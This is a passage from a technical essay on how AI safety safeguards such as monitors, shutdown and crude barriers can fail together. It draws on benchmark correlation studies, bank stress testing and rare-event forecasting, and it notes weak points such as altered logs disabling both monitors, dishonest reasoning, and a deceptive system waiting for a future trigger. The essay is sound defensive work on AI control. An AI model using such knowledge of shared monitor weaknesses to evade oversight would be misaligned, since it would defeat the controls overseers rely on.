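A few studies have also measured how often a whole group of models fails together, which can't be determined from pairwise results alone. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, gave 12 models 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions. They fitted a Gaussian copula to every pair, with an average latent correlation of 0.55, and compared its prediction with the number of models that were wrong at once. The prediction matched closely, including how rarely nine or more models got the same question wrong.

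This is some evidence against a large common shock on ordinary medical questions, but it doesn't show that joint failure is negligible. If 12 models are each wrong on a quarter of questions and have a latent correlation of 0.55, a Gaussian copula predicts that all 12 will be wrong on about 1.6% of questions, compared with one in 17 million if their errors were independent. The Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence hardly matters at such high individual error rates. The choice of copula matters far more for monitors that fail once in a thousand demands, so the close match provides little evidence about them.

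Turkmen and colleagues also derive a limit on what any number of models can achieve. If each has accuracy α and every pair has latent correlation ρ, the best way of combining their answers is still wrong with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

For an accuracy of 83% and a correlation of 0.55, this is about 10%, however many models the developer adds. If the developer instead blocked an action whenever any one model objected, missed harm would fall towards zero as the group grew, but false alarms on harmless actions would rise towards 100%. Five models chosen for how well they complement one another did only slightly better than the five most accurate, getting 16.3% of questions wrong compared with 17.0%.

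*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on legal questions, shows the difference between voting and stacking. The best model was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, a majority vote was wrong on 15.7%, and all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%. At least one other model was therefore right on about five-sixths of the questions the best model got wrong. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and using them would require knowing which model to believe.

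An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found that 37 models were all wrong on 160 of about 12,000 questions, or 1.3%. Some of these may be marking errors like Chen's. But if the answer key were wrong and the right answer were among the options, the models would probably all have chosen it, and they did not always choose the same option.

### Why the results do not extend to more capable systems

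When the models answering benchmark questions become more capable, they fail together less often. But the system that safeguards monitor may also become more capable, which makes its actions harder to judge. In the load model, more capable safeguards have higher thresholds, while a more capable monitored system increases the load. Monitors built from these models could therefore fail together more often in use even if the models failed together less often on every benchmark. None of these studies measures how joint failure changes as an opposing system becomes more capable.

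The trend towards similar mistakes does not settle the matter either, because models' mistakes can become more similar while their joint failures become rarer. Suppose that two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, and that the second is wrong in 40% of the first's failures. They fail together on 8% of questions. If better versions are each wrong on 5% of questions, and the second is wrong in 70% of the first's failures, they fail together on only 3.5%. However, the second model now cuts the first one's errors by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.5. The existing data are consistent with a change of this kind, but they do not show how far it would continue, and faulty questions may account for part of it.

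Zinner's experiments come closer to extreme conditions because they put many models under the same stress. Severe conflicts in the models' instructions made joint failure 4.3 times as common (interval 3.4 to 5.9). Giving the models the same false evidence had a modest effect in an older group and an unclear effect in a newer one. The result for conflicting instructions shows that a single condition can make different models fail together, but Zinner created that condition deliberately and did not estimate how often it arises in use.

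The limits of human judgement also affect the count of joint errors, because someone must know the right answer to record one. If every model makes the same mistake on a question beyond human ability, the record will probably show a confident consensus.

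## Testing a set of safeguards under extreme conditions and stating the result

A developer cannot learn from language models' exam results how often a particular set of safeguards will fail together, so the developer has to test that set. In a sound test, the developer lists what the safeguards share, chooses a load, runs every safeguard on the same demands, raises the load in stages, and then works backwards from a joint failure.

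Bank supervision and safety engineering both have relevant experience. The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) sets out what bank supervisors learned from the stress tests that missed the 2008 crisis. The Financial Stability Board (2018) lists the more general principles that later replaced it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply the methods engineers use for aircraft and nuclear plants to AI. They think nobody understands how AI systems work internally well enough to certify them, so they put little trust in the AI and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can check by conventional means.

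### List the safeguards and what they share

Bloomfield and Rushby start by identifying what harm could occur and how rare it has to be. They offer a speculative scale of failure rates, from one in a thousand for weak assurance to one in a billion for strong assurance and one in a trillion for threats to human existence. A developer should set the target failure rate first because it determines what testing can contribute. A few hundred tests can support a claimed failure rate of one in a hundred, but not one in a million.

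The developer then writes down everything each safeguard needs in order to work. A hypothetical list might look like this.

| Safeguard | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Correct judgements of the model's answers during training |
| Monitor that reads actions | Complete logs; staff who respond to alerts |
| Monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Complete logs; honest reasoning; staff who respond to alerts |
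| Shutdown | A full list of running copies; staff with authority to act |

Both monitors depend on the logs, so anyone who can alter the logs can make both fail at once. This common shock should have its own entry in the risk estimate. The list of safeguards should include only those running in the situation under study, since several of the usual ones were not running in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

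A common mistake is to draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car in which a separate program checks each planned manoeuvre. If the checker and the driving program rely on the same picture of the surroundings, and it omits a pedestrian, both treat the road as clear.

Dividing the work between teams can hide shared weaknesses too. According to the Basel Committee, many banks tested each type of risk in a separate unit before the crisis, so they could not see which exposures would cause losses at the same time. Some retail lenders were cutting back on subprime mortgages while traders remained optimistic about securities backed by the same loans. One team should therefore be responsible for the whole list of safeguards.

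### Choose the load and its levels

Testers need a way to measure how extreme the conditions are without looking at which safeguards failed. They could use, for example, the length of the task, the number of attempts an attacker may make, the system's permissions, or the gap in capability between the system and its monitors.

Capability is usually the main concern, but testers cannot increase it at will. They can imitate part of an increase by pairing a current system with an older monitor, by telling the system how the safeguards work, or by giving skilled human attackers more time. None of these methods can test the safeguards against an ability that no existing system or person has.

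The Basel Committee warns that separate tests may miss interactions, so testers should vary the conditions one at a time and then together. For example, an agent might be safe with either a long task or internet access, but dangerous with both.

The committee also recommends testing a wide range of severities. Before 2008, the scenarios that banks called severe typically produced losses no larger than one quarter's earnings, and senior managers often dismissed harsher ones as implausible. A developer can guard against this by setting the severity levels in writing before anyone sees a result, and by including at least one level more severe than anything on record.

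### Run every safeguard on the same demands

Because individual failure rates do not determine the joint failure rate, testers need to run every safeguard on every demand and keep the full record, including any scores. They should let the remaining safeguards run even after one has blocked the action. Stopping at the first block would still give the joint failure rate, but it would not show how the others would perform if that safeguard were later removed.

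If n independent demands produce no joint failure, testers can still put an upper limit on the true rate. Chen uses the standard Clopper–Pearson method for this. At 95% confidence, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so 300 demands without a joint failure support a limit of about 1%, for that mix of demands only.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar warning about long records without failure. Without other information, n hours without failure imply only about an even chance of another n hours without failure. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours. But if good engineering evidence gives engineers sound reasons to be 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Bloomfield and Rushby think developers can have such reasons for a simple conventional guard, but not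 for a neural network.

They also argue that no feasible test can establish to a high standard that safeguards are independent, although tests can show that they are not. Testers should therefore focus on finding joint failures.

Marking errors can ruin this step, as they did Chen's original count of questions that every model got wrong. An even earlier version of Chen's marking program looked for the first letter of an answer, which understated one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. People should check every apparent joint failure and a sample of apparent successes, since an AI judge may accept the same wrong answer as the monitors.

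Some safeguards are needed too rarely in practice to be tested this way. To test shutdown, a developer can hold unannounced drills in which staff must find and stop harmless programs running in unexpected places. A dozen drills are too few to show that the failure rate is low, but they can reveal a missing list of places to check or an unclear chain of command.

### Raise the load in steps

Joint failure is more common and easier to measure at higher loads. The table uses the earlier load model, in which each of three safeguards has a threshold of 3 and its own variation of 0.6.

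| Load | One safeguard fails | All three fail | Joint failures expected in 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8% | 0.011% | 0.03 |
| 2.5 | 20% | 0.83% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 38 |
| 3.5 | 80% | 51% | 152 |

Running 300 tests at load 2 would almost certainly produce no joint failures, while running 300 at load 3 would measure the joint failure rate fairly well. At each level, testers can compare the joint failure rate with the product of the individual rates. If the joint rate is much higher, the safeguards share something besides the chosen load, and the developer should return to the list of dependencies.

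Reusing the same attacks at every level is a mistake, because a real opponent would adapt to whatever blocked the last attempt. Developers should also withhold some test cases from the teams that improve the safeguards. Otherwise, the safeguards may work only on the cases they were tuned to pass.

Extending the curve beyond the highest tested level is riskier still. The Basel Committee advises banks to simulate scenarios in which the statistical relationships in their models break down. A developer could do this by recalculating the risk assuming that, at the highest level, the safeguards always fail on the same demands. They would then all fail together as often as the most reliable one fails.

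### Work backwards from a joint failure

A *reverse stress test* starts with a given amount of damage and looks for scenarios that would cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test calculates the damage from a given scenario. An industry group recommended the method to banks in August 2008, and supervisors still use it. In *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the European Central Bank told 110 banks to assume that their main capital ratio had fallen by at least three percentage points and to work out which geopolitical events could cause that.

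For AI safeguards, testers start by assuming a demand on which every safeguard has failed. In the load model, three safeguards fail together half the time at a load of about 3.5, so testers would ask which combinations of task, permissions and attacker could produce that load. If the developer adds a safeguard that fails on 5% of demands at any load, no load makes all four fail together half the time. Testers then have to ask what could disable the added safeguard completely, such as a manager granting an exception to meet a deadline.

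The ECB points out that when a scenario has to be implausibly severe, the bank may have little risk, or its model may respond too weakly to the scenario. Similarly, a safeguard may seem to fail only 5% of the time because it is strong, or because nobody has tried hard enough to defeat it.

The ECB also found that banks' planned responses looked reasonable for each bank alone but might not work if many banks acted together. 40% planned to sell loan portfolios or other assets, which is harder when many banks are selling at once. AI safeguards can have the same problem if they all send their alerts to the same few engineers. The ECB did not let banks count on new government rescue measures, and developers should be equally reluctant to assume that someone outside the company will step in.

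The banks' scenarios varied widely, from wars and sanctions to cyberattacks. A developer can get similar variety by having several teams write scenarios separately. The exercise identifies ways the safeguards could fail but doesn't estimate how likely they are. After 2008, the Basel Committee concluded that estimating the probability of stress events in advance is problematic, because the relationships behind the estimates tend to stop holding under stress.

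### State the result as a sum over regimes

The developer can now combine the results without hiding the extreme conditions in an average. If regime r covers a share wᵣ of demands and all the safeguards fail together at rate Jᵣ within it, then

P(all fail) = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + …

Tests at chosen loads give the values of J. The values of w have to come from usage records or forecasts, and are usually much less certain.

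In the opening example, the probability that all three safeguards fail together is 0.00000076 on an ordinary demand and 0.729 on an extreme one, where each safeguard fails with probability 0.9. Only the share of extreme demands varies across the table.

| Share of demands in the extreme regime | Joint failure from ordinary demands | Joint failure from extreme demands | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
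| 0.01% | 0.00000076 | 0.000073 | 0.00007 |
| 1% | 0.00000075 | 0.0073 | 0.007 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.729 | 0.73 |

The safeguards are the same in every row, but the risk varies by a factor of about 10,000. The last row covers a model so capable that every demand is extreme, or an opponent who can always create extreme conditions.

A developer should therefore publish the joint failure rate for each regime as well as the total. For example, it might report that the three safeguards failed together in 73% of tests in the extreme regime, that it expects them to fail together on fewer than one in a million ordinary demands, and that it expects between 0.01% and 1% of demands to be extreme. Readers who disagree with that last forecast can then substitute their own. The developer should also report the number of tests, the versions of the system and its safeguards, and how freely the attackers could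 adapt.

### Choosing a fourth safeguard

Suppose the developer can add only one more safeguard. One candidate is another AI monitor, which fails on 1% of ordinary demands but 90% of extreme ones. The other is a crude barrier, such as a fixed rule that blocks whole categories of action, which fails on 10% of demands in every regime. The table's figures depend on the assumption that, within each regime, either candidate fails independently of the three existing safeguards.

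| Share of demands in the extreme regime | Joint failure with the existing three | With the AI monitor added | With the crude barrier added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000076 | 0.0000000076 | 0.000000076 |
| 0.01% | 0.000074 | 0.000066 | 0.0000074 |
| 1% | 0.0073 | 0.0066 | 0.00073 |
| 100% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.073 |

The monitor is ten times as reliable as the barrier on ordinary demands, so a test that used only those would favour the monitor. On extreme demands, the monitor reduces joint failure by only 10%, while the barrier reduces it by 90%. The barrier gives the lower total risk whenever more than about one demand in 8.6 million is extreme.

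A crude barrier may also block a lot of harmless work. Bloomfield and Rushby propose putting more refined protection in front of it so that it seldom has to act. Nuclear plants have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that brings the plant back within safe bounds, and an emergency shutdown system. The limitation system is not reliable enough to guarantee safety, but it reduces the number of disruptive shutdowns. An AI monitor could likewise steer an agent away from forbidden actions before the agent reaches the barrier. The monitor and the barrier can therefore be worth having together, provided the developer does not rely on the monitor for much protection under extreme conditions.

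The barrier's advantage depends on its failure rate staying at 10% in extreme conditions. Testers should therefore put most of their effort into attacking the barrier.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Several methods estimate the probability of events that ordinary testing would probably never produce. They could reduce the number of tests a developer needs, but they all require someone to describe the conditions in which the system will operate.

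A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses once may still have a small chance of producing dangerous instructions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p, and forecast the highest p among many more queries than they tested.

Their method converts each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly linearly with ψ when ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the highest p is about 0.0003 among 100 queries and 0.018 among 1,000. For the top query, −log p has halved from about 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, the highest p will be about 0.14 among 10,000 queries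 and 0.37 among 100,000.

The method worked fairly well in tests on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When it used 900 queries to make forecasts for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings, it underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. A developer could apply the same method to joint failure by estimating, for each query, the chance that every safeguard fails.

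Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and leave changes in that distribution to future work. Even without such a change, the method can miss a separate regime. In the three-safeguard example, every ordinary demand has a joint failure probability of 0.00000076, so a sample with no extreme demands would show no upward trend, and the forecast for a million demands would still be 0.00000076. About a thousand of those demands would be extreme, each with a joint failure probability of 0.729.

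The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wants to use a network's internal structure to estimate the probability that it will cause a catastrophe, without having to find an input that leads to one. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes that developers can specify a distribution of inputs and build a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the problem in small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They note that a change in the input distribution can make rare failures much more common.

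In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a catastrophe requires three events, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the events are independent, the product rule applies and the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Researchers can then estimate it from about three million samples instead of 10¹⁸.

An analysis that overlooks a shared cause can be badly wrong. The center describes a network that calculates the same complicated value twice and checks whether the results match. They always do, but a method that does not track their common origin treats them as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

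The technique is at an early stage. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports some estimates within 30% of the true value for probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could measure with similar computation. The networks it studied had random weights, and the center has not yet extended the result to trained networks. Unlike sampling, the approach could in principle detect a dangerous regime that never appears in a test, as long as the specified distribution gives that regime some probability. It could still miss a deceptive system waiting for a future event that the testers do not know about, and it cannot analyse a model that nobody has trained yet.

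*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a whole process instead of a single network. Its example is a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse, and delivering them. An analyst gives each stage a distribution of delays or losses, joins the stages with a copula or a model of how one failure leads to another, and simulates the process many times.

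Where data on AI are missing, Perrier borrows a "lookalike" distribution from a similar process, such as older warehouse robots, and adds a small probability ε of a much more extreme failure. Experts choose ε and the shape of the extreme part, then revise them as data arrive. The model can include a regime that has never occurred only if an expert adds it. In the three-safeguard example, changing ε from 0.01% to 1% would raise the estimated risk about a hundredfold. The simulation can show how a failure spreads through a process, but it provides no new evidence about how often extreme failures occur.

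### What bounds and ranges can decide

If nobody knows how common the extreme regime is, a critic could fairly object that a single risk figure such as 0.007 is an invented number made to look scientific. But a bound or a rough range is enough for many decisions, including the choice of a fourth safeguard.

Suppose the developer knows each safeguard's failure rate in the extreme regime but not how the failures are related. Each of the three existing safeguards works on 10% of extreme demands, so together they cover at most 30%. Adding the AI monitor raises this to at most 40%, so all four fail together on at least 60% of extreme demands. If the developer adds the crude barrier instead, all four fail together on at most 10%, because the barrier itself fails no more often than that. Even in its worst case, the barrier therefore leaves far fewer joint failures than the monitor does in its best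 case.

The barrier's failure rate under extreme conditions is the most important figure here, and it is relatively easy to test. If the barrier withstands 29 independent extreme tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that this rate is below 10%. With more tests, the developer could reach the same conclusion despite an occasional failure. The tests must include attackers who search for weaknesses.

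A developer can also use a range to decide whether a set of safeguards meets a target. Suppose the target is a joint failure rate below one in 10,000 (0.01%), and the developer's forecasters think that between 0.001% and 0.05% of demands will be extreme. The existing three safeguards would fail together on between 0.0008% and 0.037% of demands, so they might miss the target. With the crude barrier added, the range is 0.00008% to 0.0037%, so the safeguards would meet the target on every forecast, even though the forecasts differ by up to a factor of 50.

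If some forecasters thought that 1% of demands could be extreme, the upper end would rise to 0.073% even with the barrier, and the developer could no longer claim to meet the target. Averaging the forecasts to get a figure below 0.01% would hide that disagreement. The developer would need better evidence about how common extreme demands are, or another safeguard that still works when they occur.
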